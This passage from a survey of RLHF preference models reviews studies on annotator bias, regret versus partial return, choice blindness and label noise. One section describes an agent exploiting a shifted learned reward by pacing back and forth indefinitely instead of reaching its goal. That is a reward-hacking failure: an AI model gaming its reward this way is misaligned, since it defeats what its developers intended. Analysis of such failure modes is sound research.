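These three studies, from 2019 to 2021, used demonstrations, mostly in very small worlds. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) applies bias correction to comparisons of a language model's answers. It keeps the Bradley–Terry formula but gives each comparison its own β.

A language model acts as a judge and estimates the probability D that the annotator's chosen answer reflects a cognitive bias. The comparison's weight is then

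β = logistic(k(θ − D)), where logistic(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

θ is the threshold at which β falls to one half, and k sets how sharply it falls. On the larger dataset the researchers used θ = 0.4 and k = 30. A D of 0.3 then gives a β of 0.95, and a D of 0.5 gives 0.05.

A lower β weakens the label's effect on the reward model. If the two answers start with equal scores, the gradient pushing them apart is 0.48 for a label with β = 0.95 and about 0.02 for one with β = 0.05. One correct label can therefore outweigh three biased ones. Lowering β for every label wouldn't help, because that only rescales the rewards.

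The researchers used two sets of questions written to provoke biases, BRU and CogBias. BRU has 205 multiple-choice questions on eight biases, and CogBias has about 29,000 usable cases covering 29 biases. A typical BRU topic is the conjunction fallacy, in which people rate "bank teller and feminist" as more probable than "bank teller". The researchers reduced each question to a correct answer and a biased one, then generated labels that favoured the biased answer three times out of four. They trained a reward model on these labels and used that model to train a policy.

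On CogBias, the original language model chose the correct answer 42% of the time. The results after training depended on the proportion of biased labels:

| Biased labels per correct label | Correct answers with β fixed at 1 | Correct answers with β set by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 83% |
| 3 | 2% | 68% |
| 5 | 2% | 54% |

At the 3-to-1 ratio, other fixed values of β and random values did no better than β = 1. On BRU, the policy trained with the judge's weights scored 49%, about what coin tosses would score, against 9–10% for the alternatives. Its 8-point improvement over the untrained model, measured on 21 test questions, wasn't statistically significant. The method also worked with a second language model on CogBias, and it didn't significantly reduce scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods.

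The gains are large, but most of the information about which answer is right comes from the judge. It scores the chosen answer as well as the question, so its scores effectively determine which labels are trusted. When it scored only the question, accuracy on BRU fell to 9%. On CogBias, accuracy rose by over 80 points for the 21 biases that the judge recognised more than 85% of the time, but by at most one point for the four that it recognised less than 55% of the time. A reward model trained on the judge's verdicts alone would have been a more informative comparison than a fixed β, because it would show what the annotators' labels still contribute.

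For CogBias, the researchers used 20 labelled examples of each bias to find the biases on which the judge was usually wrong, and reversed its scores for those. Without such examples, a judge that shares the annotators' bias could give the biased labels more weight. Horter and colleagues note that language models learn human biases in training, though they expect recognising a bias to be easier than avoiding it.

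Simulated annotators produced the labels, and the 3-to-1 ratio did not come from measurements of RLHF data. Every question also had a correct answer. When an annotator prefers a blunt reply to a gentle one, there may be no correct answer to show that the preference is biased. Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism, and defend overruling people only where long-running psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally.

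### Annotators with limited attention

Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, proposes a more general error, which is that annotators don't notice everything that matters. The model replaces the Bradley–Terry log-odds with

log-odds of choosing A over B = η + β × (r(A) − r(B))

Here r is the reward the annotator would assign after careful thought, β is the attention the annotator gives this pair, and η is a default tendency, such as favouring the first answer or a familiar format. Xing presents the form as motivated by, but not strictly derived from, economic models of people who weigh the benefit of information against the effort of getting it.

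An even split between two answers can then mean that they are about equally good, or that one has a serious flaw that few annotators noticed. Bradley–Terry treats both cases as a small reward gap. Collecting more labels can't distinguish them, because researchers can estimate from the labels only η plus the product of attention and the reward gap. Even if the researcher knows β and knows that η is zero, halving attention roughly quadruples the number of labels needed to tell which answer is better.

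Uneven attention can also reverse a ranking. Suppose A, B and C have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and there are no default tendencies. Annotators compare B and C carefully (β = 2), but pay less attention to A and B (β = 0.4) and to A and C (β = 0.2). They prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 60%, and B to C 88%. The majority prefers the higher-reward answer in every pair, but B wins 64% of its comparisons on average and A only 60%. With equal numbers of each pair, Bradley–Terry fitting ranks answers by average win rate, so it puts B first. This reversal can occur with a single annotator, whereas the earlier conflicts between majorities and average win rates arose from differences between people.

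Xing looked for signs of this in Chatbot Arena votes, dropping ties and rarely compared pairs to leave 15,001 votes on 32 models. Under Bradley–Terry, the log-odds around any loop of models should sum to zero. No set of scores could fit 4.2% of the total variation in the log-odds (their weighted sum of squares), compared with an average of 2.5% in simulations where Bradley–Terry was true (p = 0.008).

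This is decent evidence that no single set of scores produced the votes, but the misfit is small. Counting ties as half a win each weakened the result to p = 0.06. It is weak evidence about attention because, as Xing acknowledges, pooling different prompts and voters could produce the same pattern.

The second test used an existing dataset in which 25 people judged which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle, so the true difference in closeness was known. Some participants were six times as sensitive to this difference as others. On average, participants took 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. Response times therefore gave information about the size of the difference, which a single choice revealed almost nothing about.

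Xing suggests that annotation platforms record response times for this reason. That could help if annotators slow down on hard comparisons. But an annotator who never notices a hidden flaw may answer quickly, which would make the pair look easy. We can't settle this with the bars, because judging an angle is very different from checking a long answer for a false claim.

### Where the simulated errors come from

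Lindner and El-Assady (2022), in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, call B-Pref a promising step but object that none of its simulated errors is grounded in research on cognitive biases and that it uses no human data. Researchers continued to use its annotators. For example, *RIME* (2024), a method for learning from noisy preferences, takes its definitions of simulated annotators from B-Pref.

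The objection applies less to some other work. Chan and colleagues took several of their biases from psychology, including loss aversion and a disproportionate preference for immediate rewards, but they tried a range of strengths for each bias rather than estimating them from people. Horter and colleagues used questions that target documented biases, but chose the error rate themselves.

Lindner and El-Assady argue that a realistic model would have to vary with the person, the setting and time. An expert can judge things that a novice can't, a doctor may check a medical system more carefully than a phone user checks an assistant, and motivation can fade during a long session. They admit that such models would probably make learning harder, and that researchers use simple ones largely because they are tractable.

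B-Pref's careless annotator makes mistakes at the same 10% rate on every pair. A tired annotator would make more mistakes late in the day, and one who skims would make most of their mistakes on answers with well-hidden flaws. A simulation can show how much damage either pattern does, but the error rates have to come from experiments with people.

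## Experiments with people whose reward is known

Researchers can't observe a person's reward function directly, so they can assign one for an experiment. They teach participants the rules and scores of a small game, show them pairs of short clips from it, and ask which clip is better. Because the researchers know the reward for every move, they can calculate each preference model's prediction for each pair and compare it with the participants' answers.

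Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used a game about a delivery van on a ten-by-ten grid in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022). Each move subtracts 1 point, or 2 on brick. Reaching the destination adds 50 points and hitting a sheep subtracts 50, and either one ends the game. Some squares hold a coin, which adds 1 point, or a roadblock, which subtracts 1. The researchers presented the points as dollars and let participants drive the van around practice maps. Each participant then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips, and could answer "same" or "can't tell" instead of choosing one. The researchers dropped the "can't tell" answers and removed anyone who did badly on a comprehension test or preferred hitting a sheep to avoiding it. That left 1,812 comparisons from 50 people.

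An experiment like this can test how people turn a reward into a choice, but not whether they have a stable reward function of their own, because the researchers supplied the reward function.

### Partial return and regret

The standard model for clips assumes that people judge by partial return, the sum of the rewards in the clip (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ). Knox and colleagues proposed that people judge by regret instead, meaning how far the decisions in a clip fall short of the best ones available. If every move has a certain outcome, the formula is

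regret = V(start) − (partial return + V(end))

where V(s) is the highest total reward that the agent could still collect from position s. Both models use the Bradley–Terry formula, here with β = 1. One puts partial return in place of the reward, and the other puts in regret with a minus sign, because less regret is better.

In the main example, the agent loses 1 point with each move, and each clip contains two moves. Suppose both clips start six moves from the goal. In the first clip the agent moves two steps away from the goal, and in the second it moves two steps towards it. Both clips have a partial return of −2, so the partial-return model predicts that people will choose each clip equally often.

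The best possible total from the start is −6. After the first clip, the goal is eight moves away, so the best total is −2 − 8 = −10 and the regret is 4. After the second clip, the goal is four moves away, so the best total is still −2 − 4 = −6 and the regret is 0. The regret model therefore predicts that people choose the second clip about 98% of the time.

The two models can also predict opposite preferences. One clip might end just before a speeding car hits a brick wall, while another shows a car escaping a crash with a scrape. The scrape is the only penalty in either clip, so the first clip has the higher partial return.

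When outcomes depend partly on chance, the formula above would assign regret to a good decision that happened to turn out badly. Knox and colleagues therefore define the regret of a single move as V(s) − Q(s, a), where Q(s, a) is the average total from making move a in position s and playing as well as possible afterwards. By this definition, buying an overpriced lottery ticket has the same positive regret whether the ticket wins or loses, whereas partial return is higher for the clip in which it wins.

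### What each kind of comparison can reveal

Suppose someone who judges by regret compares every possible pair of clips many times. A clip has zero regret if it contains only best moves, and positive regret otherwise. The clips that no other clip beats are therefore exactly those made of best moves, and from them we can tell which moves are best in every position. Under any reward function that fits all the comparisons, the same clips must have the lowest regret, so that function has the same best policies as the person's own.

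Knox and colleagues' identifiability theorem requires only that people prefer the clip with lower regret more than half the time and choose equally often between clips with equal regret, so it doesn't depend on the exponential. It also holds when the learner has to infer the discount rate along with the reward. It meets Skalse and Abate's weaker standard of equivalence.

Knox and colleagues prove that comparisons based on partial return can fail to identify an equivalent reward in three settings.

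- **People make no mistakes.** Suppose an agent can take 0 for certain or gamble, with an even chance of winning W or losing 10. The gamble is worth taking only if W is above 10. Someone who judges by partial return always ranks the winning clip first, the safe clip second and the losing clip last, whether W is 9 or 11. With some noise, the frequency of mistakes would reveal how large W is. Someone who judges by regret prefers both gambling clips to the safe one when W is 11, and the safe one to both when W is 9, so no mistakes are needed.
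- **The game can end sooner or later.** If a reward function gives +1 per move instead of −1, every clip of two moves gains 4, and every predicted choice between two such clips stays the same. But the best policy changes from reaching the goal quickly to never reaching it.
- **Each clip contains one move.** The discount rate then has no effect on partial return. Suppose an agent can have 1 now or 1.5 one step later. At a rate of 0.5 it should take the 1, and at 0.9 it should wait, but comparisons of single moves can't show which rate the person has.

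The theorem's weak point is its assumption that people judge by regret, which requires them to recognise the best available play, including play that the clip doesn't show. Knox and colleagues deliberately made bad driving easy to spot in their game and optimal driving hard to work out, so participants could not meet this assumption perfectly.

### How the participants chose

The regret model predicted the participants' choices better than the partial return model did. Its average loss on held-out comparisons was 0.57, compared with 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to an average probability (geometric mean) for the participants' answers of about 57% under the regret model, about 54% under partial return, and 50% under guessing. Neither model predicted individual answers well, although any of these models has a loss of at least 0.69 when the answer is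 "same".

A second test, which didn't depend on the logistic formula, compared pairs of clips with the same difference in partial return. Participants tended to favour the clip that left the van better placed relative to where it began, with rank correlations of about 0.3. Partial return can't explain this because it doesn't account for where a clip starts and ends.

Knox and colleagues then trained reward models on the participants' comparisons and computed the best driving policy for each. With training sets of about 180 comparisons or more, both preference models always led to near-optimal driving. With sets of about 18 to 90, the regret model did so more often. The researchers had collected a second round of comparisons solely to help the partial-return model. Without that round, the partial-return model led to worse driving than random moves.

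These results are decent evidence that regret describes people's preferences better than partial return does in this game, though the instructions may have encouraged participants to judge by regret by stating that the aim was to maximise the van's financial outcome. The results also make it puzzling that Christiano and colleagues, and many others since, trained capable agents on real people's judgments while assuming partial return.

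### When regret is mistaken for reward

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, offer an explanation. They suppose that people judge by regret while the training algorithm assumes partial return. The algorithm fits a number to each move so that the sums over clips account for the choices. Each number is the negative of the move's regret, known as its optimal advantage. In the example with the goal six moves away, a step towards the goal has an advantage of 0 and a step away has −2, whereas the original reward was −1 for both.

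Using optimal advantages as rewards does no harm if they are exact. The best move in every position has reward 0 and every other move has a negative reward, so the highest possible total is 0 and only the best moves achieve it. The optimal advantage is the original reward plus a form of potential shaping. Training is also easier, because the immediate reward already shows which move is best. In simulations, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm needed less experience with the learned advantages than with the true rewards.

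The trouble arises because comparisons of equally long clips don't reveal whether a constant has been added to every number. If training happens to add 1.5, a step towards the goal is worth 1.5 and a step away is worth −0.5. An agent can then earn 1 per round trip by pacing back and forth indefinitely, so a policy that maximises the total will never reach the goal. Adding a negative constant can instead make an agent finish a task that it should continue.

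Knox and colleagues checked how often this matters in 1,080 simulated training runs on small grids. They compared a policy that treated the learned numbers as rewards with one that took the highest-numbered move in each position, a choice that adding a constant doesn't change. The two performed differently in only 75 runs. In 73 of those, the better policy was the one the researchers had predicted from whether the most rewarding loop had a positive or negative total.

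Developers can reduce the problem by including clips that run past the end of the task, with a reward of zero for each step after it. Comparing clips that finish early with clips that keep going then pushes the value of the best move in each position towards zero. Developers can also make every episode the same length, as Christiano and colleagues did. The mistake is therefore mostly harmless when the task has a fixed length or the zero point is right, but Knox and colleagues warn against relying on it, because training often introduces an arbitrary bias towards or against finishing.

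### Learning a policy directly from regret

If a developer can already tell which move is best from the learned numbers, they may not need a reward function. Learning one under the regret model is also difficult, because regret depends on the best possible play, which changes every time training adjusts the reward. Knox and colleagues had to approximate regret using a set of policies prepared in advance.

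Contrastive preference learning, which Joey Hejna and colleagues proposed in 2023, avoids this. Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, who treat partial return and regret as the two mainstream models, explain that it uses the relationship between the optimal advantage and the optimal policy. If an agent maximises reward while keeping its moves somewhat random, the optimal advantage of a move is α times the logarithm of the probability that the best policy gives it, where α sets how much randomness counts. Substituting this into the regret model gives

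P(A preferred to B) = π(A)^α / (π(A)^α + π(B)^α)

where π(A) is the product of the probabilities that the policy gives to the moves in clip A. (The full version also includes discounting and a weight that regularises training.) Suppose α = 1, and the policy gives the two moves in clip A probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 and those in clip B 0.5 and 0.4. The products are 0.72 and 0.20, so the predicted chance that the person prefers A is 0.72/0.92, or 78%. If the person did choose A, training makes the moves in A more probable relative to those in B.

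The procedure is ordinary supervised learning, with no separate reward model or reinforcement learning stage. The developer therefore has no separate reward function to inspect, or to use for training a new policy if the environment changes.

### Getting people to follow the formula

A developer who prefers one formula could also change how people answer so that their answers fit it. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) tested three ways of doing this in the delivery game. Each was used to try to steer one group's answers toward partial return and another's toward regret.

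In the first experiment, the screen displayed each clip's partial return or regret, with no instruction to use it. In the second, participants learned to calculate partial return or regret and practised choosing by it, with feedback. They were taught partial return as the "score so far" and regret as the "biggest possible final score". The third experiment changed only the question participants saw. The control group saw "Which path do you prefer?", the partial-return group "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", and the regret group "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

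In a follow-up to the second experiment, the researchers trained people on the delivery game and then collected their preferences in a different game, with a spaceship, asteroid fields and new scores. The table gives the percentage of choices that matched an error-free version of each formula, first in the control group and then in the group the researchers tried to influence.

| Intervention | Match with partial return | Match with regret |
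|---|---|---|
| Showing the quantity | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Training, same game | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Training, new game | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
| Rewording the question | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

Regret matched the control group's choices better in every experiment, even with the neutral question about which path people preferred. This supports Knox and colleagues' original finding.

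Showing people the quantity had large effects for both partial return and regret, but it requires a known reward function, which developers don't have in practice. Training worked for both formulas in the same game, but in the new game it worked for partial return and had no effect for regret. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect fatigue, since the regret group found it harder to focus and rated themselves worse at the calculation. Another possible reason is that people already chose largely by regret, which left less room for improvement. Rewording the question significantly increased agreement only with partial return.

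The groups were small, with nine or ten people each, except in the first experiment, which had about 40 per group. The main significance tests compared individual choices, so they probably overstate how certain we can be that the results would hold for other people. The researchers also excluded many participants for failing comprehension checks. In the same-game training experiment, they removed 1 of 11 people in the regret group but 9 of 19 in each of the others.

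Another follow-up added tunnels that sent the van to a random exit, so that a good decision could turn out badly. This let the researchers separate regret from the change in expected return, which adds a clip's rewards to the improvement in the van's prospects and so gives credit for luck. (Henrik Marklund and Benjamin Van Roy proposed a similar measure in 2024, the bootstrapped return, which does not assume that the person values positions by optimal play or knows how the environment works.) The researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to encourage people to judge by the change in expected return. The wording didn't shift choices significantly towards that model, but did shift them towards regret.

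### Better measurement or manufactured agreement

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that they change only how people express their reward functions, not the reward functions themselves. That is plausible for the delivery game, where "Which path has the higher score so far?" and "Which path reflects better decision-making?" are different, answerable questions about the same scores. If the algorithm assumes that people are answering one of these questions, it makes sense to ask that one, because the vaguer "Which path do you prefer?" leaves each participant to guess which is meant.

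Teaching people to follow a formula more closely is of little use, though, if the formula discards information needed for training. In the same-game training experiment, the group that learned to judge by partial return followed the formula far more closely than the control group, yet reward models trained on its answers led to worse driving. The researchers attribute this to partial return's identifiability problems. The policies trained on the regret group's choices did improve.

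Agreement after training also does not show how people would judge by themselves. The partial-return group rated how often they agreed with the rule they had learned at 4.2 out of 7, compared with 6.3 for the regret group. The partial-return group was partly just following instructions. This may be acceptable when the developer wants only the scores, since someone can add up each path's score correctly without thinking that the higher-scoring path is better.

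The intervention is more worrying when the feedback teaches people what to value. A trainer needs some reward function to mark a practice answer wrong. Everyone had agreed on the scores in the delivery game, but in chatbot training the marks would reflect the developer's opinion of good answers. The new-game experiment suggests that it would be safer to teach the rule on a toy problem and then let people apply it to their own values. However, the space game also had assigned scores, so the experiment didn't test whether people can apply the rule to their own values.

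### Beliefs about what the agent can do

The regret model assumes that people compare an agent's decisions with the best possible ones. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, argue that people also consider what the agent can do. In their example, a car can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road away from it. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver but worse for a clumsy one, so an annotator who overestimates the car's ability may teach it to take the cliff road, where it will fall off.

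Their model keeps the regret formula but replaces optimal play with the play the annotator expects. Suppose one clip ends just before a move that will either win 1 or lose 1, while a safe alternative is worth 0. An annotator who expects perfect play values the risky clip at 1 and prefers it. Under the same reward function, an annotator who expects the agent to make the losing move 60% of the time values the risky clip at 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 and prefers the safe one.

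Dandekar and colleagues define the ideal belief as the one that leads to the best policy that can be trained on a given set of pairs. They prove that if an annotator's estimate of one move's value differs from the ideal by δ, the trained policy loses at most δ/(1 − γ) in total reward, where γ is the discount factor. With δ = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, the loss is at most 5. The proof assumes that annotators compare single moves and make no mistakes, and that the policy treats each position separately.

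They also simulated an agent that moved at random some fraction of the time on a grid with cliffs, and annotators with correct or incorrect beliefs about that fraction. For an agent that never moved at random, the average return was 7.9 if the annotator knew this and 3.5 if the annotator expected random moves 10% of the time. For an agent that moved at random half the time, it was −7.4 with the correct belief and −8.5 if the annotator expected perfect play. The correct belief usually gave the best result, but when the agent moved at random 10% of the time, assuming perfect play worked better. Underestimating the perfect agent lowered the return much more than overestimating the one that moved at random half the time, so the usual assumption of optimal play did fairly little harm in this setting.

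To test whether beliefs affect real choices, the researchers showed people videos of a simulated self-driving car. One group first saw the car drive well, a second saw it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw neither video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips, each showing a faster legal drive and a more cautious legal one. Participants judged these clips by their own values, rather than by scores like the van's.

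After filtering, each group had 46 people. Those who had seen the crashes favoured cautious driving more than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, with a Cliff's delta of 0.31. In a random pair with one person from each of these two groups, the person who had seen the crashes was 31 percentage points more likely to be the more cautious one than the less cautious one. The group that saw neither video didn't differ significantly from either of the others.

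Beliefs about the car may not have caused the difference. Watching a crash might make people more worried about driving in general, which would change what they value rather than what they expect of the agent. The group that saw crashes expressed more concern in written comments about the car's skills, so the video probably changed their beliefs, but it may have changed their values too. The analysis also kept only answers that people gave with extremely high confidence, and the videos could have affected which answers those were.

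Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing annotators how the current agent behaves before they judge it. In their view, this becomes manipulation when the examples are unrepresentative. A developer who hid the agent's failures could use the same method to steer people towards riskier choices.

### From grids to conversations

The choice between partial return and regret makes almost no difference in the most common use of RLHF, where people compare two complete answers to the same prompt. Both answers have the same starting point, and if nothing follows them, the future is worth zero in both cases. The difference in regret therefore equals the difference in reward, and both formulas reduce to ordinary Bradley–Terry.

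Immediate reward and regret can favor different responses when a conversation continues. Suppose a user asks for a travel plan but forgets to mention the dates. One response guesses the dates and produces a plan with a reward of 2, after which the user leaves. The other asks for the dates, which has a reward of 0 but leads to a plan with a reward of 5. An annotator who judged by immediate reward would choose the guess 88% of the time, while one who judged by regret would choose the question 95% of the time, because the guess has a regret of 3 and the question has none.

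In their 2023 paper, Knox and colleagues point out that developers have trained chatbots to maximise the reward model's score for each response separately, even though the chatbots hold conversations. The training code is the same whether the score is interpreted as a reward or an advantage, but this approach makes little sense for a reward, which should be added up over the conversation. It makes sense if annotators judge by regret, because the score is then an advantage and the best response is the one with the highest score.

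The interpretation would start to matter if a developer added up the scores over a conversation. A constant in the reward model is harmless for single responses, but it would then favour longer or shorter conversations, just as it made the agent on the grid pace back and forth. The same could happen with an agent that writes software or uses a browser over many steps.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues expect their methods to be most useful for such longer tasks and recommend testing them on robots. Their own experiments and those of Knox and colleagues used grids. Lin and Brown use simulated control tasks and a preliminary language-model-style task, but they study safety rules that different users share, not which formula describes people's preferences. Evidence from the delivery game may not carry over to a software agent, because regret is much harder for an annotator to judge in the agent's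 work. Most people can see that a van is driving away from its destination, but to judge whether the agent's twentieth code edit was the best available, an annotator must know what the remaining edits could achieve and how well that agent would make them.

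## Tests of whether annotators' labels reflect stable preferences

An annotator who judges the same pair of answers twice will sometimes contradict herself, as Bradley–Terry predicts. If she picks the better answer 73% of the time, her two judgments will match with probability 0.73² + 0.27², or about 61%. A changed judgment is therefore not evidence against the model unless it changed for a reason that the formula leaves out, such as the wording of the question.

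### Answers that depend on the question

For about sixty years, psychologists and political scientists have studied how people's stated preferences change. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that RLHF researchers have mostly ignored this work.

In 1971, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic described preference reversals, in which people often chose one gamble over another but then put a higher price on the one they had turned down. If choices and prices both came from the same rewards, noise could occasionally make someone pick the wrong gamble, but it couldn't make choices favour one gamble and prices favour the other. A developer who collected comparisons and another who collected ratings could end up with opposite rankings.

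Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's 1981 work on framing showed that wording can change people's choices even when the facts are the same. For example, people choose differently when they hear that a treatment has a 90% survival rate than when they hear that it has a 10% mortality rate. If a question's wording biases most annotators in the same direction, collecting more labels with that wording makes the developer more confident in a wrong estimate without correcting the bias.

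Slovic argued in 1995 that people often construct a preference while answering, from whatever considerations come to mind. The PRISM survey, a source of RLHF data, asked 1,500 people in 75 countries to write down principles that an AI should always follow. According to *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), the median participant spent 13 minutes on the survey of about 20 questions, or roughly 40 seconds on each. Few participants can have had an answer ready. If the considerations that come to mind vary at random, the variation in labels looks like ordinary noise, but a labelling interface that draws attention to tone will give tone more weight in everyone's labels.

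People also answer when they have no opinion, and researchers call such answers non-attitudes. Philip Converse found in 1964 that the same people's answers to the same political questions at different times were only weakly correlated on several issues, which suggested that many had no stable attitude to report. If people without an opinion chose at random, a Bradley–Terry model would still be fairly accurate, since random choices only shrink the reward gaps. But they may use a shortcut instead. Suppose 60% of annotators have an opinion about two answers and favour the shorter one by three to two, while the other 40% have none and pick the longer one because it looks thorough. The longer answer then wins 64% of comparisons, and the reward model scores it 0.58 higher.

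### Choice blindness

In a choice-blindness experiment, researchers secretly replace the option a person chose with one the person rejected, then ask for an explanation of the choice. In the original experiment, which used photographs of faces, people missed 87% of the swaps when they happened. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) applied the same method to RLHF annotation.

Fifty crowdworkers each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers from the HH-RLHF dataset. On half the trials, a second page showed one answer by itself, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one", and asked for a reason. On four trials per person, the page showed the answer the person had rejected.

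Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went undetected, and 39 of the 50 people never objected. One participant had chosen an answer that linked Lucifer's title of "morning star" to the planet Venus. The page then showed the other answer, which called Lucifer himself a planet, and the participant praised that answer for its specific and accurate information.

The experiment mainly tests memory and justification. People forgot which answer they had picked, or at least didn't say they remembered, and many readily found reasons for the other one. Developers shouldn't expect to find bad labels by asking annotators to explain them.

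The original choices may still have been meaningful. Participants made them with both answers in view, before the swap, and someone can choose for a good reason and then forget it after reading a lot of unfamiliar text. Wu also checked which answer each explanation fitted. After 34.5% of the swaps, people gave reasons that matched the answer they had originally chosen, even though the other one was on the screen. After 21%, their reasons matched the swapped answer, and after 35.5% they wrote something too vague to classify, such as "Good response. I like it". The matches with the original answer suggest that at least some choices had a basis.

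The 91% also measures failure to object, which can differ from failure to notice. Some people who objected to none of the swaps described them in a questionnaire afterwards. Crowdworkers may not think it worth arguing with a website. The page also gave them no way to look at both answers again, whereas professional annotation platforms often keep both on display.

A direct test of stability would be to show people the same pair again without deception, which Wu leaves for future work. Some older choice-blindness studies come closer. When people believed they had chosen a face that they had actually rejected, the false belief influenced their later choices. In another study, secretly reversing people's answers to political questions shifted how they intended to vote. But these preferences changed only after researchers had misled people about their own choices. Nobody secretly swaps answers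 in ordinary RLHF, so the 91% isn't an estimate of how many labels are wrong.

### How many bad labels a reward model can absorb

Wu also swapped the chosen and rejected answers in up to half of HH-RLHF's 160,800 training pairs and trained reward models on the altered data. The main measure was the reward margin, the average gap between the scores of the chosen and rejected answers in held-out pairs. Swapping 16.3% of the labels halved the margin of a model with 86 million parameters, while a model with two billion parameters lost half its margin when 32.6% were swapped.

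The damage from swapping labels hardly showed in the usual quality check, which is accuracy at predicting people's choices. The smaller model's accuracy fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels swapped, 2.5 points with 20%, and 4.5 points with 30%.

A Bradley–Terry model should shrink the reward gap between two responses when labels become less consistent. If 95% of annotators prefer response A to response B, the gap is 2.9. Swapping 16% of the labels at random lowers A's share to 81% and the gap to 1.4. A still ranks above B, so accuracy is unchanged, and a developer could restore much of the lost scale by relaxing the penalty for drifting from the original model.

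Changes in how the model ranks responses are harder to repair. With 10% of labels swapped, the smaller model reversed its ranking of the two responses in 11% of the test pairs. Accuracy barely changed because about 6% of pairs went from right to wrong while about 5% went from wrong to right. Some of these reversals might also have happened if Wu had used clean labels and retrained the model from a different random start.

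Swapping the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins nearly destroyed the signal in both models, while swapping those on the 30% with the largest margins left it mostly intact. Wu argues that close pairs are also the most prone to choice blindness, but the evidence for this comes from language models acting as judges, not from the fifty people.

Wu chose the swap rates, so nobody knows where real annotation falls on this scale. The participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, which Wu treats as a hint that many labels are unstable. It could equally mean that the participants and the original annotators had different but stable preferences.

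### Four kinds of response

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for people who had rated the same thing twice, and sorted responses into four categories. The examples in this table come from PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot answers out of 100.

| Category | What it is | One person's scores for the same answer | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | A response with no preference behind it | A routine reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 | Exclude it or give it less weight |
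| Constructed preference | A judgment formed on the spot | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artifact | A failure of the task, such as inattention | A reply that only repeated the prompt: 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen annotators |
| Genuine preference | A real value or taste, perhaps still unsettled | A reply agreeing with a political statement: 63 and 85 | Use it for training |

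Researchers found 44 cases in which a person gave scores at least 15 points apart to identical answers from the same model to the same prompt. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine preference. These proportions don't show how common non-attitudes are, because the researchers looked only at inconsistent scores. The researchers also decided whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about each answer, so their finding that every inconsistent score for a greeting was a non-attitude is nearly true by definition.

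They also report that the median PRISM annotator gave conflicting scores in 56% of pairs with similar prompts. This figure overstates annotators' inconsistency because the answers to those prompts could differ, and someone can consistently give a good answer 80 and a bad one 40. In a narrower set of 136 conflicting pairs, only 65 had the same answer both times.

The second dataset, PluriHarms, contains ratings from 0 to 100 of how harmful various requests to an AI would be. Ghafouri and colleagues picked three pairs of requests that they considered equivalent, and found that a person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points 17% of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown.

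Swings like this are alarming, but the averages better show whether the variation is systematic. In one pair, about executives at Goldman Sachs, both requests averaged 6.2. In another, about reverse-engineering an app, the averages were 48.2 and 49.3. In both pairs, the individual swings cancelled out, as random noise would. The average shifted noticeably only in the reactor pair, from 79.6 to 64.7, so only one pair of requests in this dataset supports a systematic framing effect.

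The researchers also ran their own survey, but it provides only weak evidence because it had just 15 participants and two reworded pairs. Ratings showed a statistically significant shift for one pair but not the other, and two participants (about 13%) changed a rating by 15 points or more.

### Removing the inconsistent annotators

The paper's most striking claim is that filtering out inconsistent annotators flips the majority's harm judgment for 18.6% of prompts. It relies on a different measure of inconsistency, which doesn't require anyone to rate the same thing twice. Ghafouri and colleagues grouped the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated

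inconsistency = variance of a person's ratings within a theme / expected variance of the same person's ratings in random groups of prompts

The ratio is near 0 if a person rates everything in a theme alike, and near 1 if the theme makes no difference to how much their ratings vary. The researchers split the annotators at the median ratio and simulated panels of five, counting a prompt as harmful if most of the panel rated it above 50. Panels from the more consistent half reached different verdicts from panels drawn from the whole group on 17 prompts, and panels from the less consistent half did so on 11. The researchers don't explain how they got 18.6% from these counts, or report how many verdicts would flip if they kept a random half of the annotators.

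The more consistent annotators also rated harm about 13 points higher on average. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency biases the data towards permissiveness, which noise around a shared average wouldn't do.

But annotators can get a worse ratio by making distinctions. Suppose half the prompts are about company executives and half are about self-harm, and half of the self-harm prompts ask how to cause injury while the rest ask how to prevent it. One annotator rates every self-harm prompt 90 and everything else 10, so her ratio is 0 and her average is 50. Another rates only the prompts about causing injury 90 and everything else 10. Her ratio is about 1.3, worse than random, and her average is 30. The second annotator is more permissive and counts as less consistent, although she applies a clear rule. Some of the 13-point difference may come from people like her, so the flipped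 verdicts don't show that unstable preferences determine what counts as harmful.

### Whether an unstable choice is a weak preference

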